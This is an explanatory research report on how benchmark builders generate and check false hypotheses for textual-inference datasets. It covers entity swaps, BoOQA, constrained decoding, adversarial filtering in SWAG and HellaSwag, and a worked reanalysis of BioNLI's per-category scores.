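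Two English speakers judged 220 of the sentences. Each agreed with about 90% of the labels, but one thought a person might plausibly say only 20% of the sentences, and the other 46%. One of the sentences was "Officers are not members of laws in any context." The ratings cover both true and false sentences, so the low plausibility is due to the stiff sentence templates as well as the random words.

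Replacing a whole sentence avoids strange wording, because a person wrote the new sentence. But if the hypothesis is a single sentence, the replacement leaves nothing of the original, and a model can reject it because the topic has changed. The method makes more sense when the hypothesis is a summary of several sentences, because replacing one sentence makes the whole summary unsupported while most of the text still matches the premise. DOCNLI includes negatives of this kind.

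### BoOQA and the assumption that unreported means false

More specific predicates can make difficult negatives, because they are close in meaning to the original and often plausible. BoOQA, a benchmark introduced in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, produces them automatically from news articles. The English version works as follows:

1. Divide 7.8 million articles into windows of three days each.
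2. Use a parser to extract statements that consist of two participants and a predicate. Keep pairs of participants that appear in at least 15 articles in a window, with at least 15 different predicates.
3. Take a statement about such a pair as a positive, such as "John goes to IKEA".
4. Replace part of its predicate with a hyponym from WordNet, which gives "John drives to IKEA".
5. Check that the new predicate is in normal use, meaning that it occurs with at least 30 different pairs of participants somewhere in the corpus.
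6. Check that neither the new predicate nor any of its WordNet synonyms occurs with John and IKEA in the same window. If none does, label the new statement false.

The model under test then has to judge each statement from other statements about the same pair in that window.

The procedure has three strengths. John can't drive to IKEA without going there, so "John drives to IKEA" can't be more probable than "John goes to IKEA". The check in step 5 removes oddities such as "foul game with", and the thresholds in step 2 restrict the benchmark to events that the press covered thoroughly.

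Step 6 is the weak point because it assumes that a large pool of news articles contains "all and only the known facts". Reporters leave out unremarkable facts, and few articles would mention that a minister drove to a meeting. The label "false" is therefore too strong, since the minister may well have driven. The label "not entailed" would still be correct, because the articles don't establish that the minister drove.

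The more serious problem is that articles can support a statement without using its words. Suppose the positive is "Protein A affects protein B", and the lexical database lists "inhibits" as a more specific kind of "affects". In the premise, protein A halved the activity of protein B, but the word "inhibits" never occurs. Step 6 would label "Protein A inhibits protein B" false, although it follows from the premise, unless "halved the activity of" is listed in the database as a synonym of "inhibits".

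The filter also misses even more specific words. If an article reports that one army carpet-bombed a city, it follows that the army bombed the city, but "carpet-bomb" is not a synonym of "bomb".

The damage depends on how many candidates the articles support in the first place. Let t be that share, and let m be the share of supported candidates that the filter fails to remove. If the filter keeps every unsupported candidate, the share of mislabelled negatives is

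tm / (tm + 1 − t).

If m is 30%, 3% of the negatives are mislabelled when t is 10%, and 17% when t is 40%. The same filter therefore leaves a larger share of mislabelled negatives when the replacements are more plausible, and those replacements also make the best tests.

Nobody has measured t or m for BoOQA. Its creators checked 100 English negatives by hand, but only for whether the wording made sense, and 87 passed. They hid the participants' names and did not compare the statements with the articles, because they saw no straightforward way to check a statement against so much text.

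Other datasets show that when a text lacks a claim's wording, this is only weak evidence that the text doesn't support the claim. Demir and Canbaz describe a claim that an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision doesn't contain that phrase, so the label is "not found", and they count models as wrong if they accept the claim. But the decision cites the section of traffic law that covers this offence, and a lawyer would infer the claim from that, so the label is arguably wrong.

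Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured something similar with a program that certified a number only if the words around it also matched an entry in the result files. Human annotators found proper support for 57% of the numbers it failed to certify in one sample and 72% in another. The program was deliberately strict, so these rates don't apply to BoOQA, but they show how often a claim can be true even when a search finds no support for it.

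### Recombining true statements

When a premise states the same relation for two pairs of entities, a builder can make a false hypothesis by combining the first entity of one pair with the second entity of the other. The extended premise supports both "Protein A inhibits protein B" and "Protein D inhibits protein E", and recombining them gives "Protein D inhibits protein B". The premise supports each part of this hypothesis, but the combination is wrong. Entity substitution produced the same hypothesis earlier, because a replacement entity taken from the premise usually already has its own relation there.

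Demir and Canbaz made false hypotheses about court decisions by attributing the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority. On average, the models labelled 86% of these claims correctly, compared with 96% of claims that reversed the outcome of the case. To label the misattributed claims correctly, the models had to keep track of who held which view as well as what the decision contained.

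Recombining parts of a premise does not produce a false hypothesis if the premise also supports the new combination. For example, if the premise says that Ann and Ben each visited Paris and Rome, swapping the cities in "Ann visited Paris and Ben visited Rome" gives another true statement.

A builder can also leave every sentence intact and change only the pairing. Kovatchev and Taulé (2022), in *INFERES*, did this for a Spanish inference dataset based on Wikipedia articles about six topics, including Picasso and the Olympic Games. Language experts wrote the entailed and contradictory hypotheses, while a program made most of the neutral pairs in four ways:

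- It paired a premise with a hypothesis written for another premise on the same topic.
- It paired a premise with a random sentence from a paragraph on the same topic.
- It paired a hypothesis with such a sentence.
- It paired a premise with a hypothesis from a different topic.

One of the people who had written hypotheses then checked 60 pairs of each kind. Of the 240 pairs, 237 were neutral as intended, two were entailments and one was a contradiction, so the automatic method had an error rate of 1.25% in this sample.

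The checker found some semantic relation, such as a shared topic or name, in only 55% of the pairs, and a strong one in 26%. The remaining 45%, or 108 pairs, had none. Only 60 pairs came from different topics, so at least 48 of the 180 same-topic pairs, or 27%, had no semantic relation in the checker's judgement. One sentence from an article on Picasso may be about his childhood and another about an auction, so a model can often rely on the change of subject, as it can with SciNLI's random sentences.

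Re-pairing also produces training data with little effort. For testing, it has the opposite weakness to BoOQA's method, because its labels are reliable but many of its negatives are easy. The table below gives rough ratings for each operation, assuming nobody checks the results by hand. "Accidental truth" means the new hypothesis still follows from the premise.

| Operation | Similarity to the original | Risk of accidental truth | Risk of unnatural text | Ability tested |
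|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-type entity from the premise, or exchanged participants | Very high | Moderate, and higher if the relation can hold between many pairs | Low | Matching participants to relations |
| Same-type entity from elsewhere | Very high | Low, except for alternative names | Moderate | Noticing that the premise never mentions the entity |
| Number from the premise | Very high | Low, except after "more than" or "fewer than" | Low | Matching numbers to quantities |
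| Number from elsewhere | Very high | Low, with the same exceptions | Low | Noticing that the number is missing |
| More specific predicate | High | Moderate to high | Moderate | Distinguishing a supported claim from a stronger one |
| Random word from a lexical database | High | Very low | High | Mostly general plausibility |
| Whole sentence from another document | Low for a single sentence, high within a long summary | Very low | Low, but it may not fit the sentences around it | Detecting a change of topic |
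| Re-pairing within a topic | Low to moderate | Low | Very low | Distinguishing related text from supporting text |
| Re-pairing across topics | Very low | Very low | Very low | Detecting a change of topic |

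## How are false hypotheses written by language models, and how are they checked?

A program that swaps names or numbers can only make the changes its programmer thought of, and leaves most of the original sentence in place. A language model can write a new sentence that reads naturally and stays on topic, but nobody knows in advance whether it will be false. Benchmark builders can let a model write freely and keep its mistakes, force a false relation into the text, or ask for a particular type of error.

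### Writing freely and keeping the mistakes

Models that draw conclusions from a text sometimes get them wrong, and these errors make realistic negatives. Bastan and colleagues collected some for BioNLI in three steps:

1. Train a model to read a premise, write its conclusion and state how the two main molecules are related.
2. Divide the data into five parts and train five models, each on a different four. Each model writes conclusions only for the part it has not seen, so it can't reproduce conclusions from its training data.
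3. Compare each new conclusion with the real one. Keep it as a negative if the stated relation is wrong and the two sentences differ enough in meaning, according to an automatic similarity score.

In the protein example, the model might write "Protein A restores the activity of protein B" and describe the relation as activation. The procedure would keep that sentence and discard a correct paraphrase such as "Protein A suppresses protein B".

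Step 3 compares the new sentence only with the real conclusion, not with the premise. A model could therefore write a true sentence but name the wrong relation, which would produce a mislabelled negative. The method also produces fewer negatives as models improve, because it depends on their mistakes.

### Forcing a false relation into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding procedure uses these probabilities to choose among them. Beam search, a common procedure, extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the k most probable. Constrained decoding also requires the text to include or avoid certain phrases.

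Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, write these conditions as logical formulas. Let D(a, y) be true if phrase a occurs in text y. A builder can then demand a verb with D("inhibits", y) ∨ D("suppresses", y), where ∨ means "or", and rule out a name with ¬D("protein C", y). The ideal output is the most probable text that meets every condition. Nobody can search all possible texts, so the algorithm approximates this at each step:

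1. **Prune.** Discard any partial sentence that has broken a condition for good, for example by using a forbidden phrase. Then discard those that are much less probable than the rest or meet far fewer conditions.
2. **Group.** Sort the remaining sentences by the conditions that they have permanently met. Without this step, sentences containing only the easiest required phrases would take all k places.
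3. **Select.** Rank the sentences in each group by probability plus a bonus for a required phrase that is partly written. If the phrase is "apple tree", a sentence ending in "apple" earns half the bonus. Take the best sentence from each group in turn until there are k.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a task that gives a model several words and asks for a sentence containing all of them. A version of GPT-2 trained for the task included 82.2% of the words with ordinary beam search and 97.7% with the constraints. For GPT-2 without that training, the constraints raised the share from 8.3% to 96.0%.

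To make negatives, Bastan and colleagues used a model that marks which molecule in its sentence is the regulator and which is regulated. In the protein example, they would require protein B as the regulator and protein A as the regulated molecule. The model then has to write a sentence with the relation reversed, such as "Protein B suppresses the activity of protein A in these cells". Another version requires a different molecule from the premise, and a third forbids the original molecules in their original roles.

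The algorithm controls which words appear in a sentence but doesn't guarantee what the sentence means. A sentence could mark protein B as the regulator and still state that protein A inhibits it, and a synonym can take the place of a forbidden name.

A language model may not follow even an instruction about which words to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The small open-weight model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often used the forbidden word anyway, and naming the word in the instruction sometimes made the model more likely to use it.

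### Asking for a particular error

Prompting is the simplest method because it needs no special training or decoding. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) includes a prompt in which the model first finds the words in the hypothesis that matter most to its relation with the premise, then replaces them to produce the label that the builder wants. In the prompt's example, the premise describes men riding bicycles in a line, and the hypothesis "The men riding together" becomes "The men riding horses".

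Elaraby and Maheswari (2025), in *SynClaimEval*, use more specific requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o first summarises a long document in at most 1,000 words, a step borrowed from an earlier method called CLIPPER, and writes true claims based on the summary. It then changes each claim according to a named error type. Applied to "Protein A inhibits protein B", the requests could give these results:

| Error type | Request | Possible result |
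|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Add plausible information that the document neither confirms nor contradicts | Protein A inhibits protein B by binding to it directly. |
| Negation | Reverse the polarity | Protein A does not inhibit protein B. |
| Entity or relation | Swap or replace participants, or change their relation | Protein B inhibits protein A. |
| Discourse | Reverse cause and effect, or misrepresent what the evidence supports | The recovery of protein B caused the removal of protein A. |

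Elaraby and Maheswari class the last three types as contradictions, although the role swap in the third row is only neutral.

They then tested whether a variety of errors makes better training data by training two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on sets of 4,000 claims, half of them true. The false claims were all unverifiable in one version and evenly split between unverifiable claims and contradictions in the other. They tested the models on their own synthetic claims, on sentences from model-written summaries (UniSummEval) and on claims about long financial reports (FinDVer).

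Across all the ways of generating claims, including two based on graphs, the mixed errors gave better results in every case except Qwen on the synthetic claims. Most of the differences were small. Qwen's F1 differed by at most 0.01 between the two versions, while the largest gap for Llama was 0.08, on FinDVer.

Training on these claims affected Qwen's scores more than the choice of errors in them did. Its F1 on FinDVer fell from 0.66 to 0.60–0.62, whichever errors the training set contained, while its F1 on UniSummEval rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69–0.70. Llama gained more. Its F1 on FinDVer rose from 0.55 before training to a best of 0.65 when the training set combined the synthetic claims with examples written by people.

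Since the test sets stayed the same, the experiment shows how error types affect learning, but not which types are hardest to detect. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.97 on the synthetic test, which it had written, but 0.81 on FinDVer and 0.71 on UniSummEval. Only part of this gap can reflect how easy the synthetic errors are, because the three tests contain very different shares of true claims, which also affects F1.

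### Keeping what a model fails to reject

A language model can write hundreds of candidate hypotheses for each premise, and a builder then has to choose among them. Adversarial filtering does this with a second model, the reference model. It discards the candidates that the reference model classifies as false and keeps the rest.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method for a looser kind of inference. Each question gives the start of a scene from a video caption and asks which of four endings is most likely. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right answer is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong ones is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". The right ending usually comes from the real caption. The wrong endings came from the following procedure:

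1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each scene, and a few of them become the initial wrong answers.
2. A program randomly assigns 80% of the scenes to a training set and the rest to a test set.
3. It trains classifiers on the training set to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test set, it replaces generated endings that the classifiers spot easily with others from the pool that they find more convincing.
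5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random splits until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among one real and nine generated endings. People then reviewed the remaining endings and removed gibberish and any generated ending that they preferred to all the others. In the finished dataset, people answered 88% of the questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

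BERT appeared within months of SWAG and scored over 86% on it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*, and concluded that BERT had largely learned to recognise machine-written text. It still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings without the scene, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Guessing would give 25%.

A stronger filter could not have fixed SWAG, because filtering can only select from the endings the generator supplies. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT as the reference model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because nearly all the endings in the pool were easy to detect. With endings written by GPT, a better generator, its accuracy fell below 30%.

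HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and a large version of BERT to filter them, and added longer passages from the how-to website WikiHow. That version of BERT scored 47.3% on the resulting benchmark, and people scored 95.6%.

### The case against HellaSwag

HellaSwag became a standard test for new language models. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined its 10,042 validation questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate them all and people to check a sample. They found that:

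- 85.1% had a wrong ending with an utterly implausible phrase, such as the advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats";
- 68.6% had a language error in at least one wrong ending, compared with 24.1% that had one in the correct ending;
- 8.0% had more than one correct ending.

The second comparison exaggerates the difference between wrong and correct endings, because each question has three wrong endings and only one correct one. If each wrong ending independently contained an error as often as the correct ending does, 56% of the questions would have at least one wrong ending with an error, which is modestly below the observed share.

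Chizhov and colleagues also removed the context and asked ten models to choose from the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models correctly answered about 18% of the questions without the context. Memorising the benchmark could explain some of the unchanged correct answers, but it would not explain why models often repeated their wrong answers.

The right ending may be the most plausible both with and without the context, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a question is useless. When choosing from a list of all four endings, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on about 92% of the questions with the context and 70% without it. The context helped substantially, but even without it the model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag still gives some information about a model's general ability, but they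 reject it as a measure of common sense.

The filter removed the clues that BERT could use in 2019, but it could not remove clues that only later models could use.

### What filtering does to a test

Filtering makes tests harder for models other than the reference model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this with 18 models and four datasets. It used AFLite, a version of the method that starts from a finished dataset and removes the examples that simple classifiers usually get right using the reference model's internal representations. Before filtering, most of the models scored 80–90% on the inference corpus MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model as the reference, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%.

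The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of reference model. A model nearly always fell several places when it was the reference model, and it never rose. Phang and colleagues point out that some of these changes may be noise, because small differences decide the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. Noise would not explain why the reference model kept falling. A reference model can still outscore every other model, as BERT did in the original HellaSwag comparison.

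The same problem can arise when people write the examples. For ANLI, an inference dataset, workers tried to write hypotheses that a particular model would misjudge. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that a new copy of RoBERTa scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance.

Filtering also keeps flawed items. On MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, human annotators agreed less on the examples that survived than on the datasets as a whole, and agreement fell further as the reference model got stronger. Some of these examples may be difficult, but a good model's correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong.

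Suppose a generator produces 1,000 hypotheses labelled as negatives, but 50 of them are actually entailed. A reference model rejects 80% of the real negatives and accepts 90% of the entailed hypotheses. The filter keeps whatever the model accepts, which is 190 of the 950 real negatives and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. This raises the mislabelled share from 5% to 19%. A better reference model, right 95% of the time on both kinds, would raise it to 50%.

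Human review after filtering can remove many of the false endings that are actually plausible. In HellaSwag, people could initially identify the real ending for only 60% of the filtered video captions. Workers rated how realistic the generated endings were, and Zellers and colleagues replaced those rated realistic and kept the scenes with the highest agreement. Human accuracy rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, so some of the apparent difficulty had come from acceptable endings that were labeled wrong.

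*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes a variant that depends less on a single model. It averages the errors of two small models over five random splits and uses the examples with the highest average error as the test set. Averaging may cancel out some weaknesses specific to one model, but both models will appear to fail on a mislabelled example. Phang and colleagues suggest combining more varied models and scoring disputed examples against the whole spread of human answers instead of a majority label.

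### Checking by people

The most direct check is to have people read a sample of negatives with their premises. Bastan and colleagues had two biomedical graduate students check 50 of BioNLI's model-written negatives, and 86% passed. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is wide, from about 74% to 93%.

Results also depend on what the checkers are asked to do. Elaraby and Maheswari had three annotators compare 540 claims with their sources, and the annotators confirmed 97–99% of the labels in each category (true, unverifiable and contradictory). But they could see the labels they were checking, which makes it easy to let a doubtful one pass, whereas FEVER's annotators had to choose a label themselves.

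SWAG's workers did not know which ending was real, and agreement was much lower. They rated each ending likely, unlikely or gibberish, and two workers gave the same answer 64% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers rated a third of the generated endings "likely". This is acceptable in a multiple-choice test if the real ending is better, but many of those endings would have doubtful labels in a benchmark that judges each hypothesis separately. Zellers and colleagues used one worker per question after the first 1,000, so they could not measure agreement on most of the dataset.

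### Checking by machine

Automatic checks can cover a whole dataset, and the simplest ones compare wording. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained Llama models to write wrong answers for MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A program rejected any wrong answer that duplicated another or overlapped with the correct one, and the model then generated another. Replacing MMLU's original wrong answers with the new ones lowered the accuracy of 21 models by about five points on average but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.99).

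A stable ranking does not prove that the labels are right, because a flawed question can lower every model's score by a similar amount. Comparing words also misses answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. For example, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about how an atomic number changes. The correct answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong answer.

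Balepur and colleagues used language models to look for supposedly wrong answers that were in fact correct, and flagged at least one in 10% of MMLU's questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro's. MMLU-Pro gives up to nine wrong answers per question instead of three, so the rate per answer may be no higher, but even one such answer makes a question faulty.

These automatic judges are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators on 82% of judgements about writing flaws, including this one. Balepur and colleagues' judges found more than one correct ending in 18% of a sample of HellaSwag, while Chizhov and colleagues reported 8.0% for the validation set. Different samples and instructions may explain some of that gap, but neither figure is a precise error rate.

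Reliability also varies with the type of error. Elaraby and Maheswari asked GPT-4o to judge the claims it had written. On average across their four sources and two document lengths, it agreed with 99% of the negation labels, 91% of the unverifiable ones, 84% of the entity errors and 80% of the discourse errors. Human annotators had confirmed 99% of the contradictions, so either GPT-4o misjudged many of the subtler claims or the annotators were too lenient. A model that checks its own claims may also repeat its own misunderstanding.

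An automatic verifier that discards every hypothesis labeled false that it accepts as true removes the kind of item that adversarial filtering keeps. The verifier may accept such a hypothesis because the label is wrong, which would justify discarding it, or because the item is hard, which would justify keeping it. Acceptance alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, so the safest use of a verifier is to select items for people to read.

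*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) proposes a check of this kind for multiple-choice tests. Song and Park replace all the wrong answers with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If several models still miss it, a person reviews the question. The models may have failed because of the strange new options, so Song and Park don't treat a failure as proof of a flaw. Their method can expose a bad question or a wrong answer key, but it can't find an answer marked wrong that is actually correct, because it removes those answers before testing.

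### When a missing statement counts as false

A prompt for an unverifiable claim relies on the assumption that the premise doesn't support the added information. BoOQA relies on a similar assumption when it treats unreported statements as false. But a model could turn the protein conclusion into "Laboratory experiments show that protein A inhibits protein B". The premise never mentions a laboratory, but most readers would infer one, so the new claim is entailed.

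When a document is long, a model that writes from a summary may also invent a detail that the summary lacks but the full document contains. The human audit of *SynClaimEval* can't rule this out for longer documents, because it covered only claims from documents cut to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o agreed with the unverifiable labels slightly more often for documents of up to 16,000 tokens than for the shorter ones. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-4o could also have overlooked a supporting detail in a long text.

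### How mislabelled negatives change the score

Let e be the share of supposed negatives that the premise actually entails. A model rejects real negatives at rate r and accepts entailed hypotheses at rate a. The real negatives make up 1 − e of the total, and the model rejects a share r of them. The mislabelled ones make up e, and the model wrongly rejects a share 1 − a of them, which the benchmark counts as correct. The measured rejection rate is therefore

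(1 − e)r + e(1 − a).

A perfect judge has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores 1 − e. If e = 0.15, close to the 14% that failed BioNLI's audit, a perfect judge scores 85%.

Now take 1,000 supposed negatives, of which 850 are real and 150 are entailed. The table compares four models:

| Model | r | a | Real negatives rejected | Mislabelled negatives rejected | Measured rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
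| Perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 850 | 0 | 85.0% |
| Good model | 90% | 90% | 765 | 15 | 78.0% |
| Overcautious model | 90% | 60% | 765 | 60 | 82.5% |
| Model that rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 850 | 150 | 100.0% |

The overcautious model scores higher than the good one, even though it is no better at rejecting false hypotheses and much worse at accepting true ones. A model can score above 85% on this test only by rejecting hypotheses it should accept.

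Mislabelled negatives also lower precision and F1. The first example in this report has 100 positives and 300 negatives. At the same 15% error rate, a perfect judge would accept the 100 positives and 45 mislabelled negatives, so its measured precision would be 69% and its F1 0.82.

If e and a are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rejection rate:

r = (measured rate − e(1 − a)) / (1 − e).

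For the good model, this gives (0.78 − 0.015) / 0.85 = 90%. The correction assumes that the model accepts mislabelled negatives as often as ordinary positives. The acceptance rate a may be lower for mislabelled negatives, because a generator was trying to make them false, which may make them harder to recognise as true.

The correction also needs a good estimate of e. An audit of 50 items in which 43 pass means e could be from about 7% to 26%. With e at 7%, a measured rate of 78% implies a true rate of 83%. With e at 26%, the formula gives 102%, which is impossible, so e must be somewhat lower. The audit is too small to distinguish a model that misses one false hypothesis in six from a model that misses none.

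## What happened when one benchmark compared nine kinds of negative?

BioNLI applies role swaps, replacements, negation and machine-written text to the same set of scientific conclusions. Bastan and colleagues report a separate rejection rate for each of its nine kinds of negative, so readers can compare them with the same model and the same source documents. The scores are dated, because they come from two small models related to BERT that were current in 2022.

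### The nine kinds

Each premise in BioNLI is 3 to 15 sentences of findings from a biomedical abstract, and each true hypothesis is the conclusion that follows them. Bastan and colleagues found these conclusions by searching for phrases such as "we conclude that". Markers around the names of two molecules in each hypothesis show which one regulates the other.

The main example comes from a study of barley cells. The plant hormone ABA raised the pH inside the cells before they began to express the gene RAB-16. Raising the pH artificially did not switch the gene on, but preventing the rise greatly weakened ABA's effect on the gene. The researchers concluded that the ABA-induced rise in pH is correlated with the gene's expression and essential for it, but not enough to cause it.

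The table gives a shortened example of each kind of negative. Those with an asterisk are invented, and the rest come from the paper.

| Kind | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | The two names change places, but the markers stay where they were | The pH-induced increase in ABA ... |
| Swapped positions | The two names change places and take their markers with them | The pH-induced increase in ABA ... |
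| Outside entity | A name that the premise never mentions replaces one of the two | The integrin-induced increase in pH ... |
| Entity from the premise | Another name from the premise replaces one of the two | The methylamine-induced increase in pH is correlated with the gene's expression.* |
| Number | Another number from the premise replaces the right one | ABA raised the pH to 7.11 (instead of 7.30).* |
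| Negation | One verb changes polarity | The increase is not correlated with the gene's expression. |
| Antonym | A word for an effect changes to its opposite | The ABA-induced decrease in pH ... |
| Constrained generation | A language model writes a new conclusion with the wrong molecules in the two roles | A proton gradient helps uracil leave yeast cells. (The real conclusion was that it probably does not.) |
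| Free generation | A language model writes its own conclusion and gets the relation wrong | ABA lowers the pH inside the cells.* |

The two role swaps differ only in their markers. Without the markers, both turn the barley conclusion into the same sentence. The two swaps make up 4,000 of the 7,126 negatives in the test set, so a reader of plain text would see the same 2,000 false conclusions twice.

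### What the experts did and did not check

In the experts' audit, 22 of 25 freely generated sentences and 21 of 25 constrained ones passed, or 86% overall. The experts checked none of the seven rule-based kinds, which make up 98% of the test negatives.

The paper's example of a generated negative is doubtful. The hypothesis is that the ABA-induced increase in pH precedes the expression of RAB-16. As plain text, this follows from the premise, since it appears in the abstract in almost the same words. It can count as false only because its markers label ABA as the regulator, while the markers in the original conclusion label pH. Since ABA raised the pH, the "false" version seems to assign the roles correctly.

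Replacing verbs with antonyms can also produce a hypothesis that is true. If the original sentence is "Inhibiting A promotes B", changing one verb makes it false. But if the program changes both, the result is "Promoting A inhibits B", which may well be true. Nobody has measured how often this happens in BioNLI.

### Rejection rates by kind

Bastan and colleagues trained two models, BioLinkBERT and PubMedBERT, each once on complete pairs and once on the hypotheses alone. The table shows the results for BioLinkBERT, which did slightly better.

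| Kind | Number in test set | Rejection rate, hypothesis only | Rejection rate, with premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside entity | 1,524 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Swapped positions | 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Swapped names | 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Negation | 810 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Number | 314 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Antonym | 340 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Free generation | 21 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Constrained generation | 102 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
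| Entity from the premise | 15 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

BioLinkBERT rejected over 90% of role swaps without seeing the premise, so they are a weak test of whether a model understands who does what to whom. Bastan and colleagues attribute this to the markers. The model could learn that the marked regulator is normally the subject of the sentence and the regulated entity its object, then reject any sentence that breaks the pattern.

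This explanation fits swapped positions better than swapped names, because a name swap leaves the markers in their original places. The model must have used something else for name swaps, possibly awkward wording. In the barley paper, for example, the pH inside the cell is written as "pH(i)", and the swap turns this into "ABA(i)", which means nothing.

Seeing the premise helped the model most with false numbers and with entities that the premise doesn't name. The results for numbers are better evidence of inference because the false number also appears in the premise, so the model can't reject it just because it is missing there. The model rejected 81% of the hypotheses with false numbers, compared with 54% when it saw only the hypothesis, so it probably learned something about which number belonged to which quantity.

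Bastan and colleagues also examined 50 of BioLinkBERT's errors. The largest group, 26%, involved molecules with similar or overlapping names. Another 20% involved noun phrases in which a detail as small as a hyphen can change which molecule acts on which. In 18%, the abstract described two related experiments on the same molecules, but only one experiment was relevant to the conclusion.

### The same rates give 0.76 or 0.93

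If every kind counts equally, BioLinkBERT's average rejection rate is

(0.97 + 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.81 + 0.86 + 0.59 + 0.56 + 0.57) / 9 = 0.76.

Counting every negative equally means multiplying each rate by the number of examples of that kind and adding the results. This gives about 6,637 rejected negatives out of 7,126, or 0.93, which is this report's own calculation from the published rates and counts. For the hypothesis-only model, the two averages are 0.61 and 0.80.

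The paper's results table lists 0.76 as the F1 for all negatives, but that figure matches the plain average of the nine rates. The other models' figures also match their plain averages, apart from small rounding differences. This affects the paper's headline result, an F1 in the mid-70s, because it averages the 0.76 with an F1 of 0.77 on the positives.

An ordinary F1 for the negatives can be estimated. Let T be the number of true hypotheses that the model accepted. It also accepted about 489 negatives, and there are 2,000 positives, so the F1 on the positives is

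2T / (T + 489 + 2,000) = 0.77.

T is therefore about 1,560, so the model accepted 78% of the true hypotheses. These counts give an F1 of about 0.93 on the negatives, and the headline figure would be about 0.85. This assumes that Bastan and colleagues calculated the F1 on the positives in the usual way over the whole test set.

Neither average is a neutral measure of the model's ability, because neither weights each kind of mistake by how often scientists or language models make it. In the equal average, one entity swap from the smallest group counts as much as 133 name swaps. In the weighted average, role swaps make up 56% of the total because every conclusion has two names to swap and few have a suitable number to replace.

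The choice of average can reverse a comparison. Bastan and colleagues also trained BioLinkBERT on a smaller set with at most 500 negatives of each rule-based kind, so that the generated kinds made up a larger share. Its equal average rose from 0.76 to 0.79, but its weighted average fell from 0.93 to 0.91. The smaller set therefore seems better for recognising negatives by the first measure and worse by the second.

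### Were the hard kinds "barely better than chance"?

The paper's abstract describes performance on constrained generation as "barely better than chance". Bastan and colleagues say much the same about antonyms, free generation and entities from the premise. They report an average rejection rate of 55.4% for these four kinds, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the samples are too small to support this. A rate of 0.57 on 21 freely generated negatives means that the model rejected 12 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.76, so the model could be much worse than chance or right three-quarters of the time. The sample of entity swaps is even smaller, at 15, and a rate of 0.50 isn't possible with 15 examples, so either the rate or the count must be slightly wrong.

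The other two kinds have larger samples, with intervals of about 0.46 to 0.65 for constrained generation and 0.54 to 0.64 for antonyms. The antonym result is therefore a little better than a coin toss and much worse than the results for role swaps.

The experts rejected 16% of the 25 constrained sentences they checked, so even a perfect judge might score only 0.84 on this kind of negative. Correcting BioLinkBERT's score of 0.56 for mislabelling gives a true rejection rate of about 0.62, but this estimate is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

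BioLinkBERT rejected 56% of constrained negatives, which should be compared with the roughly 22% of true hypotheses it rejected. If the model had been unable to distinguish the two, it would have rejected both at about the same rate. A coin toss is also the wrong comparison, because it would reject half of the true hypotheses too.

But this doesn't mean it was checking them against the premise. By the same calculation, the hypothesis-only model rejected about 12% of the true hypotheses and 53% of the constrained negatives. It could therefore recognise many of these negatives from their wording alone, and adding the premise gave no clear improvement. The same is true of antonyms. Their rejection rate rose by 11 points with the premise, but so did the estimated share of true hypotheses that the model wrongly rejected.

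### Grouping each conclusion with its false versions

Bastan and colleagues also measured how often a model was right about both a conclusion and every false version of it. They used the development set, 3,000 separate conclusions that they had already used to choose the best version of each model. About 39% of these conclusions had four false versions, and none had all nine.

The paper reports no case in which a model labeled the true conclusion and all its false versions correctly. Models labeled at least 70% of the false versions correctly in only 30% of cases. The paper interprets these results as evidence that the models lacked robust reasoning.

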